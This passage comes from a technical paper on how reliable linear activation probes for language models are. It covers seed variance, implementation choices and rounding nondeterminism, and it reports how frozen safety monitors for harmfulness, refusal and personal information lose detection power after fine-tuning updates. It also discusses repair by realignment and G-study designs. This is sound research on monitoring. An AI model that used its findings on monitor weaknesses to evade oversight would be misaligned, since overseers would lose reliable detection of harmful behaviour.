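If new prompts are easy to write, the best option is to write enough for several disjoint, full-size samples. Otherwise a bootstrap is usually better, though it is worth checking that the average score does not fall much below that of the probe built from all 200 prompts.

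### Measured differences between seeds

On familiar kinds of prompt, the published differences between seeds are mostly small. Lu and colleagues fitted each probe with three seeds and tested it by leave-one-out cross-validation, so the seeds did not change the training sentences. They compared the seeds at one fixed layer per model, which excludes any variation from choosing the layer again.

Across seven models, the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds ranged from 0.000 to 0.064. At the low end, the probe for Llama-3.2-1B Instruct got 30 of the 48 sentences right with every seed. At the high end, the probe for the base version of Gemma-4 E4B got 29, 23 and 30 right. These standard deviations were calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by the number of seeds. Dividing by one less, as is usual for estimating how much further seeds would vary, raises the 0.064 to 0.079.

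Their table also contains enough information for a small G-study with seeds nested within models. The estimated standard deviation is 0.157 between models and 0.043 between seeds, so seeds account for about 7% of the variance and the coefficient for a single fit is 0.93. This is high, but all the probes use the same 48 sentences, so the variance between models includes any tendency for these sentences to suit some models better than others. The seven models also range from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and a more similar group would give a lower coefficient.

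Cho and colleagues used three seeds to change the train-test split and the cross-validation folds. The standard deviation of AUROC across seeds was below 0.02 for 10 of their 11 models. Their probe is a regularised logistic regression, so the starting weights should contribute almost nothing to this variation. The standard deviation combines the effects of new training questions and new test questions, and it probably understates both because every split comes from the same pool of questions.

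These differences are larger on unfamiliar prompts. When Cho and colleagues tested probes on datasets not used in training, the standard deviation rose to about 0.20 for Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B. They suggest that these models and datasets may be poorly matched.

Stacey and colleagues found a smaller increase with five seeds. Their performance measure, the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), is 1 when the probe identifies unreliable answers as well as possible and 0 when it does no better than chance. On one question-answering dataset, the standard deviation of the PRR across seeds was 0.03 for a probe trained on the same dataset and 0.10 for one trained on summarisation. They don't say whether a new seed changed only the starting weights or also the training examples.

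The table summarises the three studies. Their standard deviations are on different scales, so 0.10 in PRR and 0.10 in AUROC don't represent the same change in performance.

| Study | Score | What the seed changes | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Accuracy | Starting weights, possibly batch order | 0.000 to 0.064 | Up to 0.13 for one model |
| Cho and colleagues | AUROC | Train-test split and folds | Below 0.02 for 10 of 11 models | About 0.20 for two models |
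| Stacey and colleagues | PRR | Not specified | 0.03 on one dataset, 0.01 averaged over three | 0.10 on one dataset, 0.05 averaged over three |

The 0.13 comes from a stricter test in which Lu and colleagues held out every sentence with a particular verb, such as "promised". For Qwen3-14B and sentences in which the subject performs the action, the standard deviation rose under all five choices of which words' activations to use, from a range of 0.00 to 0.05 to a range of 0.05 to 0.13. The pattern was less consistent for the other sentences.

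The spread grows partly because a small change in a probe's direction affects its AUROC more when the probe separates the two groups of scoring prompts poorly. Suppose the groups are three standard deviations apart along some direction and vary equally in all directions. A probe that points along this direction has an AUROC of 0.983, and turning it by 10 degrees lowers the AUROC by only about 0.001. A probe perpendicular to this direction has an AUROC of 0.5, and the same turn changes it by 0.14. A probe that transfers badly is often close to perpendicular. Cho and colleagues found a cosine of 0.08 between the directions for two of their datasets. Small differences between refits that barely change the AUROC on familiar prompts can therefore move it above or below chance on prompts where the probe transfers badly.

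A single fit can therefore be misleading. When Stacey and colleagues used the model's last layer and trained on a different task, their original seed gave a PRR of −0.33, which suggests the probe does worse than chance. The average over five seeds was −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.18.

Averaging over test datasets also reduces the variation between seeds. The standard deviation fell from 0.10 on one dataset to 0.05 over three, close to the 0.06 expected if the errors were independent and equal in size. Evidently, a seed that does well on one dataset doesn't necessarily do well on another.

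None of these studies used enough seeds to measure the spread precisely. Assuming normal effects, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about half to six times an estimate from three seeds, or about 0.6 to 2.9 times an estimate from five. So a spread of 0.000 over three seeds is weak evidence that the next seed will give the same score.

### Implementation choices that papers leave out

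Two researchers can use the same prompts and the same kind of probe but still fit it differently, for example by pooling tokens another way, rescaling the activations or using another fitting algorithm. A paper's methods section may omit some of these choices, so someone repeating the study has to guess them.

Noël compared 12 variants of this kind and attributed 27.5% of the variance to them. Differences between models contributed 0.8% in a separate analysis, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, 27.5% is too much to leave out of a reliability analysis. For ranking models, the interaction between model and variant matters most.

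Stacey and colleagues give several examples of choices that look harmless on familiar data. The figures below are PRR values for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three datasets.

| Choice | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on a different task |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, average of the answer's tokens | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Middle layer, last token of the answer | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Last layer, average of the answer's tokens | 0.51 | −0.10 |

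Using the last token instead of the average barely changes the score on familiar data but halves it on a different task. A researcher who checked only familiar data might reasonably treat the two methods as interchangeable.

Linear regression probes can perform very differently depending on how they are fitted. Averaged over Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, a probe fitted by gradient descent had a PRR of 0.52 on familiar data and 0.26 after training on a different task. Solving for the weights directly with a formula gave 0.39 and 0.05. This is probably because the activations have more dimensions than there are training examples (1,800), so many linear functions fit the training data perfectly. Gradient descent that stops early tends to keep the weights small, which has a similar effect to penalizing large weights. Adding an explicit penalty to the formula raised its scores to 0.44 and 0.11,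 still below those of gradient descent.

Like wording, implementation can be a fixed facet if a laboratory describes only the scores from its own published code. To compare models more generally, the researcher can list the implementation choices that a competent reader might make differently, apply several combinations of them to every model, and estimate the interaction between implementation and model. Any choice that the theory behind the probe requires, such as reading activations before the model starts its answer, should stay fixed.

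### Small numerical differences between runs

Scores can vary slightly between runs even when the probe and model weights stay the same. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order may depend on the batch size, the number of prompts the computer processes together. The amount of rounding depends on the numerical format.

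Khatri fitted 768 probes for three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, each with one batch size and format, then tested them with others. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. When the probes read the last token of the prompt, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points in 1,392 comparisons. Only 0.076% of individual verdicts changed.

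Probes that read the model's answer are less stable, because a small rounding difference can change the text itself when the top two candidates for the next token are almost tied. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing only the batch size altered the first generated token for 2.1% of inputs, and by the 20th token the text differed for 25% of inputs. In the more precise 32-bit format, changing the batch size altered no tokens or verdicts.

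| Where the probe reads | Average change in accuracy (points) | Verdicts that changed | Where the text matched | Where the text diverged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of prompt | 0.04 | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.18 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 0.23 | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 0.31 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

The last two columns separate inputs by whether the two runs' tokens matched at every position Khatri recorded. When the text matched, the probe gave almost the same verdicts in both runs, so nearly all the instability comes from changes in the text. At the 20th token, 12.9% of verdicts changed for inputs whose text had diverged.

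Accuracy conceals most of these changes because gains and losses cancel. If a fraction *a* of verdicts changes from wrong to right and a fraction *b* from right to wrong, then

change in accuracy = *a* − *b*

share of verdicts that change = *a* + *b*

Suppose 12 of 1,000 verdicts become right and 16 become wrong. Accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points, although 28 verdicts have changed. Khatri's changes were similarly balanced. At the 20th token, 6,671 verdicts moved from the negative to the positive class and 6,813 moved the other way.

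AUROC can hide the same problem. It changed by no more than 0.05 percentage points on average, which Khatri takes as evidence that the ranking survives. However, AUROC measures only how well the two classes separate, so examples within a class can change places without affecting it. The correlation between the two runs' scores is more informative. It was 0.961 at the 20th token, but about 79% of the inputs in that calculation had matching text. If the scores for those inputs barely changed, and scores vary as widely among them as among the inputs whose text differed, the correlation for the latter would be only about 0.8.

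So the importance of numerical differences depends on the object of measurement. They hardly affect a comparison of models by accuracy or AUROC on these tasks, but they matter more to a laboratory that uses a probe to flag individual conversations, especially if the probe is applied to generated text. Khatri recommends using software whose results don't depend on batch size, or saving the generated text and reprocessing it under fixed settings before applying the probe. His tasks are fairly easy, and he expects safety probes to be more sensitive because more of their scores lie close to the threshold.

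He fitted each probe only once, so his experiment can't show whether 0.47 points is small compared with the effect of refitting. The same cancellation can also happen between refits. The probe that got 30 of 48 sentences right with all three seeds may not have got the same 30 right each time. A researcher who wants to use scores for single examples should therefore report how often two refits classify the same example differently, and how strongly the two refits' scores correlate within each class.

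## How much the model version contributes

Refits and rounding differences can change a model's score even when its weights stay the same. After an update, the score can also change because the disposition changed or because the model now represents the disposition along a different direction. If the probe is rebuilt after the update, a third possible cause is that the refit found a different direction even though the old one would still have worked.

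### Scoring each checkpoint with two probes

A researcher can partly separate these explanations by scoring every checkpoint with both a frozen probe and a refitted one. She also needs a measure of behaviour, such as how many of a fixed set of requests the model refuses.

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Behaviour | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Steady | Steady | The representation moved |
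| Falls | Falls | Changes | The disposition changed, or the model represents it less clearly |
| Steady | Changes | Steady | The refit found a different direction |
| Steady | Steady | Changes | The behaviour depends on something neither probe reads |

Applying the new probe to the old checkpoint also helps. Suppose the old probe has an AUROC of 0.90 on the old checkpoint and 0.72 on the new one, and the new probe has 0.89 on the new checkpoint. If the new probe scores only 0.70 on the old checkpoint, the representation has probably moved. If it scores 0.89 there too, the new direction was already usable before the update, and the old probe probably relied on something else that the update removed.

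Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, compared a frozen probe with one refitted at each checkpoint on a memory task. They gave a model a list of names with a task for each, added distracting text and asked for one person's task. The probes predicted the right answer from the model's activations. During reinforcement learning on code, accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 for the frozen probe and to 0.792 for the refitted one.

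Ravulapalli and Chadha decline to split the loss into 0.072 from information the model lost and 0.078 from movement of the representation. A refitted linear probe can miss information that the model now stores non-linearly or at another layer, and the refit has its own sampling error. In another measurement on the same series of checkpoints, the model's own accuracy fell from 0.590 to 0.510 while a refitted probe showed no detectable trend.

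The ambiguity is worse when the training is meant to change what the probe measures. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits a probe for a model's beliefs on the unmodified model and applies it to fine-tuned versions. The score could change because the belief changed or because the probe no longer measures it accurately, so a change in score needs support from other measures of the same belief.

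### Frozen probes after routine updates

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measures how often frozen probes fail after the kinds of update that deployed models routinely receive. It covers two models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and four monitors. Each monitor is a linear probe for one property of a prompt: whether it is harmful, contains personal information, involves a high-stakes situation, or should be refused.

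Five of the twelve updates are forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to reduce the computing resources it needs. Six involve LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that Zolfaghari also used. Duan trained three adapters (for general instructions, refusals and the removal of personal information) and tested each one as a separate adapter and after merging it into the model's weights. The last update, QLoRA, trains a refusal adapter on a quantized model.

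For every model, monitor and layer, Duan trained five probes on random 85% subsamples of the training prompts, then froze them. Each cell in the grid compares one probe's AUROC on the same test prompts before and after a model update. Two models, four monitors, 12 updates, six layers and five probes would give 2,880 cells, but three of the quantized versions existed only for Qwen, which left 2,520.

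| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Fell by 0.05 or more | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 and NF4 quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ and AWQ quantization | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| W8A8 quantization | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

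Overall, 1.9% of the quantization cells had a large drop, compared with 43% to 54% of the fine-tuning cells. With any cutoff for a large drop from 0.03 to 0.07, the rate stays below 7% for quantization and above 35% for fine-tuning.

The monitors differ almost as much. Large drops occurred in 57.1% of cells for personal information, 35.9% for harmfulness, 21.0% for high stakes and 7.9% for refusal. These rates include the quantization cells, a third of the total, where large drops were rare. The published counts imply that, among the fine-tuning cells alone, large drops occurred in at least 82% of those for personal information and at most 12% of those for refusal. Duan suggests that the personal-information probes degraded partly because some of the adapters were trained directly to change how the model handles such text.

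AUROC understates the practical loss in detection. The median AUROC of the harmfulness probes fell by only 0.024, but the median share of harmful prompts they caught fell by 10 percentage points when the threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. For the high-stakes probes, the corresponding drops were 0.014 and nearly 12 percentage points.

The number of cells makes the rates look more precise than they are. Duan gives a 95% interval of 39.8% to 47.0% for the rate of large drops after LoRA, calculated as if the 720 cells were independent. But the cells come from 144 combinations of model, monitor, update and layer, and the five probes for each combination share most of their training prompts. The study also covers only two models, so it gives little evidence about how the rate varies between models.

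### Moved or lost?

Duan retrained the probes in 42 cells on activations from the updated model. Retraining recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. At that rate, a probe that had dropped from 0.90 to 0.80 would return to about 0.898. The updated models evidently still represented most of these properties, but along directions that the frozen probes no longer matched.

This result is clear partly because the labels don't depend on the model. A prompt that contains someone's address still contains it after an update, so a change in the model's dispositions can't explain the drop. Even the refusal monitor uses labels of this kind, taken from XSTest. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", and 200 unsafe prompts that use similar alarming words. Its labels record what a model should refuse, so the monitor's stability after refusal training is weak evidence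 that a probe for what the model actually refuses would still work after the same training.

Duan also repaired probes without any labels. The method runs the same prompts through the old and new versions and fits a map *A* that turns each new activation *x* into something close to the old one. The frozen probe then scores *Ax* instead of *x*. In a grid of 216 cells, 111 needed repair, and realignment was enough for all of them. Realignment counted as enough if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC above 0.70. That standard is lenient, but the results were much better than it required. The harmfulness probes returned to an AUROC of between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951 before the updates. When Duan deliberately mismatched the pairs of activations, the method made the probes much worse.

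Realignment is riskier when the probe measures a disposition. If an update made a model more suspicious of every prompt, the map could learn to subtract that shift, and the repaired score would show no change. Researchers who want to measure the effect of an update can reduce this risk, but not eliminate it, by fitting the map on prompts unrelated to the disposition.

### What Duan's grid could yield

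Duan's study benchmarks how far and how often AUROC fell, but it doesn't divide the variance of the scores into components, as a G-study would. The study tested every frozen probe on every update available for its model, so much of the grid is crossed and someone could reanalyse the data as a G-study.

The reanalysis should use the AUROCs rather than changes in AUROC, and treat the unmodified model as one more version. Every change for a given probe is measured from the same starting score, so a probe that scored high by chance on the original model will seem to lose more after every update.

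For Qwen, each monitor has a complete table of 13 versions, 6 layers and 5 probes. This table could be used to estimate the variance between versions and the interactions of version with layer and with refit. The refit components would be underestimated, because the probes were fitted on the overlapping 85% subsamples discussed earlier. A large interaction between version and refit would mean that an update damages some frozen probes much more than others, even when they were trained on prompts from the same pool. Differences between the two models are better treated as fixed, since two models give only one degree of freedom.

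The grid can't show how checkpoint and wording interact, because each monitor was built from only one set of prompts. The main grid also contains only frozen probes, so it can't show how much variance rebuilding would add.

### Successors on which the old probe still works

Larger changes to a model don't necessarily degrade a probe more. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, built XSTest probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor is the developer's chat model, and the other is a distilled model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 samples produced with a stronger reasoning model. The table gives the AUROCs.

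| Base model | On the base | Distilled, frozen | Distilled, rebuilt | Chat, frozen | Chat, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The frozen probes' scores changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the successor models, and the rebuilt probes scored 0.006 to 0.033 higher than the frozen ones in all eight cases. The small changes in the frozen scores seem to contradict Duan, but the successors separate safe from unsafe prompts slightly better than the base models do, which offsets some or all of what the frozen probes lost. A steady frozen score therefore does not show that the representation stayed the same.

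Tsatsos found that the difference-of-means direction turned by 17 to 35 degrees between each base model and its successor, so the representation did move. If both groups of prompts have the same spread in every direction and the difference-of-means direction turns by an angle θ, a frozen probe keeps a share cos θ of the distance between the group averages, measured in standard deviations. At 35 degrees that is 82%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.930 to about 0.89. The frozen probe for the distilled Llama model has an AUROC of 0.897. In all four distilled models, the frozen probe kept more of the separation than the angle predicts, perhaps because the direction turned partly along dimensions in which the prompts hardly vary.

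The level of the scores was less stable than the ranking. On a separate set of benign prompts that sound harmful, the probes flagged 29% to 42% as unsafe on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones, using the same threshold.

The most stable of Duan's four monitors also came from XSTest, so the two studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest. The position a probe reads may also matter. *Represented but misread* (2026) moved authorship probes between base models and their post-trained versions. When the probes read the activations of the text itself, the move reduced separation by at most 0.15 standard deviations on average at any depth. At the last position before the answer, even without being moved, a probe trained and tested on the post-trained version did worse than one trained and tested on the base model in four of six model families, on at least one set of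 texts. Duan's probes read the last token of the prompt. In 12 cells where they read the model's response instead, the AUROC fell by 0.082, compared with 0.030 on the prompt side.

### Scores relative to anchors

Describing each activation by its relation to other activations can make a probe less sensitive to how activations move when the model is updated. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, choose a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors. For each new prompt, they compute the angles between its activation and the anchors' activations, and use these angles as the probe's input. If an update rotated all the activations together, the angles would not change.

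They trained XSTest probes on two Qwen2.5 models, froze the probes, and fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The table shows the range of average changes in AUROC (in percentage points) across four kinds of fine-tuning.

| Model | Standard probe | Anchored, one layer | Anchored, six layers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −8.0 to −9.8 | −4.0 to −7.4 | −3.3 to −4.2 |
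| Qwen2.5-7B | −4.8 to −8.1 | −6.5 to −13.0 | −0.1 to −1.2 |

Anchoring over six layers clearly helped, but the use of angles may not be the reason, because on the 7B model the single-layer anchored probes did worse than the standard ones. Much of the improvement may come from combining six layers, and the comparison included no standard probe that used all six at once. In these tests, Bakker and Louizos kept the anchors' activations from the original model. If the argument about rotation is right, recomputing them with the updated model should have helped, but it made the six-layer probes slightly better in two cases and worse in the other six.

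The standard probes lost far more here than Duan's refusal monitor usually did, although both used XSTest. The fine-tuning data differ, and the few layers where a probe collapses affect an average more than a median. How well a frozen probe works after an update seems to depend on the combination of monitor and update, so a good result after one update is weak evidence of a good result after the next.

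### Probes carried through pretraining

The largest changes to a model's weights happen during pretraining, its initial training on a huge body of text. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, trained probes on early checkpoints and tested them on later ones. The probes predict whether the model will answer a question correctly, so they measure ability rather than disposition. They are small neural networks that read every layer, because linear probes did little better than chance on this task.

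A probe built on the OLMo3-7B checkpoint at 200,000 training steps had an average AUROC of 0.764 on that checkpoint and 0.751 on the final one. For Apertus-8B, a probe built on the checkpoint at 400,000 steps scored 0.781 on that checkpoint and 0.743 on the one at 2,627,000 steps. Liu and colleagues conclude that the relation between a model's internal states and its success is an invariant property of the architecture.

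Their own table suggests a slow drift. For OLMo3, the probe built at 200,000 steps trails a newly built one by 0.015 at 400,000 steps, 0.026 at 800,000 and 0.030 at 1,400,000. For Apertus, the gap grows from 0.010 at 800,000 steps to 0.043 at the end. The frozen probe's score alone again understates the change, because the model's success becomes easier to predict at some later checkpoints.

Liu and colleagues also deliberately damaged a checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights. With the stronger noise, the model's actual success rate fell from 0.498 to 0.292, while the rate predicted by the probe fell only from 0.516 to 0.456. The predicted drop was less than a third of the actual drop, although the probe's AUROC stayed above 0.75. A frozen probe for a disposition could understate a change in behaviour just as much, and its AUROC would not reveal the error.

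A second type of probe, which consists of LoRA weights added to the language model, transferred much worse. Its AUROC fell from 0.674 to 0.568 between 200,000 steps and the end of OLMo3's pretraining. Liu and colleagues think it transferred worse because it adjusts specific weights, which later training changes.

### Can checkpoints be a random facet?

Treating checkpoints as a random facet assumes that they are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information about their scores. Successive versions of a model rarely meet this assumption, because each version starts from the previous one and so resembles it, and because developers train in a deliberate direction. The gaps for OLMo3 and Apertus widen as versions get further apart in training.

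Correlation between neighbours makes an average over versions less reliable than it looks. Suppose checkpoint effects have variance σ²_c, neighbouring versions correlate at ρ, versions two steps apart at ρ², and so on. The average of *n* versions then has variance

(σ²_c/*n*²) × [*n* + 2Σ(*n* − *k*)ρᵏ], summing over *k* = 1, …, *n* − 1

With five versions and ρ = 0.8, the error variance is 0.72σ²_c, so the five are equivalent to about 1.4 independent versions. The usual analysis would underestimate the variance between versions, since five similar versions differ little, and then wrongly divide it by five as if they were independent. The resulting estimate would be about 0.07σ²_c, a tenth of the true value.

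Repeated fine-tunes are much closer to exchangeable. If a laboratory repeats the same training from the same starting model with different random seeds, the runs have no meaningful order and their labels are arbitrary. Duan trained the refusal adapter with three seeds and found that the median change in AUROC differed between them by at most 0.024. Duan reasonably takes this as evidence that no single unlucky adapter caused the failures. But 0.024 is about two thirds of the typical drop after LoRA, so one fine-tune gives only a rough idea of how a training recipe affects a frozen probe.

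Bakker and Louizos ran each setting nine times, combining three fine-tuning seeds with three data splits. Their standard errors imply that the change for a standard probe had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 4.5 percentage points across runs. If they analysed the nine runs as a crossed table, they could estimate how much of this variation comes from the seed and how much from the split.

Whether variation between seeds counts as error depends on the claim. If a laboratory claims that a certain kind of safety training reduces deception, it should treat seeds as random, because another run of the same training would produce a different model. It can leave seeds out if it is only describing the checkpoint it has deployed.

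There are three reasonable alternatives to treating successive model versions as a random facet. The simplest is to treat them as fixed, report a score for each and make no claim about future versions. This suits a lineage with two or three releases.

With many checkpoints from one training run, the researcher can model a trend by including training steps as a predictor in the mixed model. The mixed model lets the slope differ between lineages and treats only the deviations from the trend as random. Deviations at neighbouring checkpoints may still be correlated, so this needs checking. The trend also won't always be linear. In OLMo-2-7B, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that the accuracy of their memory probe jumped from 0.787 to 0.953 at the first stage of post-training and then levelled off. A fixed factor for training stage would fit this pattern better.

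The last option is to run a separate G-study on each version. This takes more work, but it can show that an update made the score more sensitive to wording, which a single pooled estimate would average out. The comparison is only useful with enough objects, such as 200 scenarios scored with each version.

### Different pretraining seeds

Models pretrained from different random seeds would be the cleanest sample of exchangeable models, but training them is expensive. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a public series of models with many saved checkpoints, estimated that 25 seeds would cost about 10 million dollars and trained one copy of each model. Researchers later released nine seeds for some of the smaller sizes.

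The closest published evidence from these seeds is about attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, rather than probe scores. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) tracked heads that attend to the previous token in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes. These heads appeared at about the same time in every seed, after roughly 1,000 training steps, but their position in the network varied considerably more than their timing. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) also studies attention heads, using all 154 checkpoints of the nine seeds of the smallest model.

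If the features that probes read also vary in position, a probe at one fixed layer could give different scores for two seeds that represent a property equally well. The researcher would also have to fit a new probe for each seed, because separately trained models don't share a coordinate system. When Bakker and Louizos moved standard probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and the same activation size, the probes did no better than chance on trivia questions. A study across pretraining seeds therefore couldn't separate the variance due to the seed from the variance due to the refit unless it fitted several probes for each seed. The released seeds stop at 410 million parameters, so such a study would have to start with simpler properties than deception or awareness of being tested.

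## Deciding how many wordings and refits to use

Once a G-study has supplied the variance components, the researcher can work out how many wordings and refits to average over.

### How averaging reduces error

Suppose the researcher uses the same training samples under every wording. Extra wordings then reduce σ²_mw but not σ²_mr, because each training sample recurs under every wording. The residual takes a new value in every combination of wording and refit, so more of either reduces it. As before, the error in a ranking is

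σ²_δ = σ²_mw/*n_w* + σ²_mr/*n_r* + σ²_mwr,e/(*n_w* *n_r*)

The shared shifts that σ²_Δ adds to this error shrink in the same way. More wordings reduce the contribution from σ²_w, more refits reduce the contribution from σ²_r, and either reduces the contribution from σ²_wr.

For Eρ² to reach 0.80, σ²_δ can be at most a quarter of the variance between models. In the invented study of eight models, σ²_m is 0.40, so the error can be at most 0.10. Solving for the number of wordings gives

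*n_w* ≥ (σ²_mw + σ²_mwr,e/*n_r*)/(0.10 − σ²_mr/*n_r*)

With one refit, this is (0.30 + 0.12)/(0.10 − 0.04), or 7 wordings. With three refits, it is 0.34/0.087, or 3.9, which rounds up to 4. The calculation for Φ is the same but uses the larger error σ²_Δ.

| Refits | Wordings for Eρ² = 0.80 | Wordings for Φ = 0.80 | Wordings for Eρ² = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 14 | 95 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 15 |
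| 3 | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| No limit | 3 | 4 | 7 |

With only one wording, Eρ² can't exceed 0.571 (0.40 divided by 0.70), however many refits the researcher runs. With only one refit, the limit is 0.909. Reaching an Eρ² of 0.90 with one refit takes 95 wordings, because the error variance can be at most 0.044 and the single refit already contributes 0.040.

If the only limit is the total number of fits, adding wordings raises Eρ² more than adding refits here. Twelve fits per model give an Eρ² of 0.842 with twelve wordings and one refit each, 0.803 with four wordings and three refits each, and 0.561 with one wording and twelve refits.

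The Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliability grows with test length, would give the wrong answer for this design. *Minimizing the number of observations* (1988) writes it as a rule for the number of conditions needed when there is only one facet. For the invented study, the rule gives 4 × 0.46/0.40 = 4.6, which rounds up to 5 wordings. This is too few because the rule assumes that extra wordings also reduce the error from refitting. Brennan makes the same point with his essay example, in which doubling the prompts from three to six raises the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.82, but Spearman–Brown predicts 0.85.

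### A new training sample for each wording

The rule becomes correct if the researcher changes the design. Instead of wrapping the same 200 tasks in every wording, she can use a different 200 tasks for each wording, with all the models still sharing the same prompts. Refits are then nested within wordings, and every new wording also brings a new training sample. With one fit per wording, the errors become

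σ²_δ = (σ²_mw + σ²_mr + σ²_mwr,e)/*n_w* = 0.46/*n_w*

σ²_Δ = 0.60/*n_w*

An Eρ² of 0.80 now takes 5 wordings instead of 7, and a Φ of 0.80 takes 6 instead of 14. An Eρ² of 0.90 takes 11 instead of 95. The number of forward passes (runs of a prompt through a model) per wording stays the same, so the only extra work is finding more tasks. In Brennan's essay figures, the same kind of gain is smaller, from 0.74 to 0.76, when each prompt has its own pair of raters.

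The G-study should still be crossed. A nested G-study merges σ²_mr with the residual, so the researcher could not work out how a crossed design would perform. Brennan recommends a crossed G-study because its variance components can be recombined for nearly any later design.

The gain also depends on how much the training sample affects the probe. Noël's directions hardly change between halves of the tasks, so new tasks for each wording would make little difference to his probes. They would probably help more with building prompts like Manek's, whose text varies from pair to pair.

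### Claims about a lineage

So far, the 0.40 has been the variance between individual checkpoints. Suppose 0.28 of it comes from differences between lineages and 0.12 from differences between checkpoints of the same lineage. A researcher who tests one checkpoint per lineage and wants to rank the lineages can't get a generalizability coefficient above 0.28/0.40, or 0.70, even with unlimited wordings and refits.

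Testing *n_c* independent checkpoints per lineage raises the limit to

0.28/(0.28 + 0.12/*n_c*)

which is 0.82 with two checkpoints and 0.875 with three. To reach 0.80 with three checkpoints, the error from wordings and refits can be at most 0.03. How many wordings this takes depends on whether a model's reaction to a wording persists from one checkpoint to the next. If it changes completely, averaging over checkpoints also reduces the wording error, and 5 wordings with three refits are enough. If it persists unchanged, the researcher needs 21. A G-study with several checkpoints per lineage could show which is closer to the truth.

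Checkpoints taken close together help much less. If the effects of neighbouring checkpoints correlate at 0.8, five successive checkpoints give a limit of 0.76, which is lower than the limit with two independent ones. Testing checkpoints from well-separated stages of development, or restricting the claim to the checkpoints tested, would be better.

### Finding the cheapest adequate design

Sanders, Theunissen and Baas (1989), in *Maximizing the coefficient of generalizability under the constraint of limited resources*, divide the cost of a two-facet study into three parts:

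cost = *c*₁*n*₁ + *c*₂*n*₂ + *c*₁₂*n*₁*n*₂

Their example is an essay exam in which each question costs 40 dollars to write, raters cost nothing to recruit, and having one rater mark everyone's answers to one question costs 80 dollars. With 3,000 dollars, the best design is eight questions and four raters, which costs 2,880 dollars and has a coefficient of 0.834. Six questions and four raters cost 2,160 dollars and reach 0.802, which is enough for someone who needs only 0.80. The larger design costs a third more and raises the coefficient by about 0.03.

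For probes, *c*₁ is the cost of writing and checking a wording, *c*₂ is the cost of assembling a new sample of tasks, and *c*₁₂ is the cost of running one sample of tasks under one wording through every model. The scoring prompts need only one pass per model, because every probe for that model can use the same stored activations.

How much computation a refit takes depends on what it redraws. A refit that changes only the starting weights of a neural probe can reuse the stored activations, so it takes almost no computation. Averaging over such refits removes the error due to the starting weights but not the error due to the training prompts. Averaging over random subsamples of the stored activations doesn't remove that error either. The average of many difference-of-means probes, each built from a random subsample, is almost exactly the probe built from the whole pool, so it keeps whatever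 is unusual about that pool. Refits on subsamples are useful for estimating how much the sample matters, but they can't replace new prompts. If the refit components describe training samples, *n_r* should count only independent samples, and each one needs new forward passes under every wording.

To find the cheapest design, the researcher can take the smallest number of wordings that reaches the target Eρ² for each number of refits, then compare the costs of these combinations. The table lists the costs, in units of *c*₁₂, for a target of 0.80, assuming that the tasks come free from an existing dataset.

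| Design | Fits per model | Cost if a wording costs 1 unit to write | Cost if it costs 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 wordings, 1 shared sample | 7 | 14 | 77 |
| 5 wordings, 2 shared samples | 10 | 15 | 60 |
| 4 wordings, 3 shared samples | 12 | 16 | 52 |
| 5 wordings, 1 new sample each | 5 | 10 | 55 |
| 4 wordings, 2 new samples each | 8 | 12 | 48 |

When wordings are cheap to write, it's best to use more of them and fit each probe once, but when they are expensive, it's worth using fewer and refitting more often. At either price, the cheapest design in the table uses new samples for each wording. The advantage of using new samples shrinks and may disappear if the tasks also have to be written by hand.

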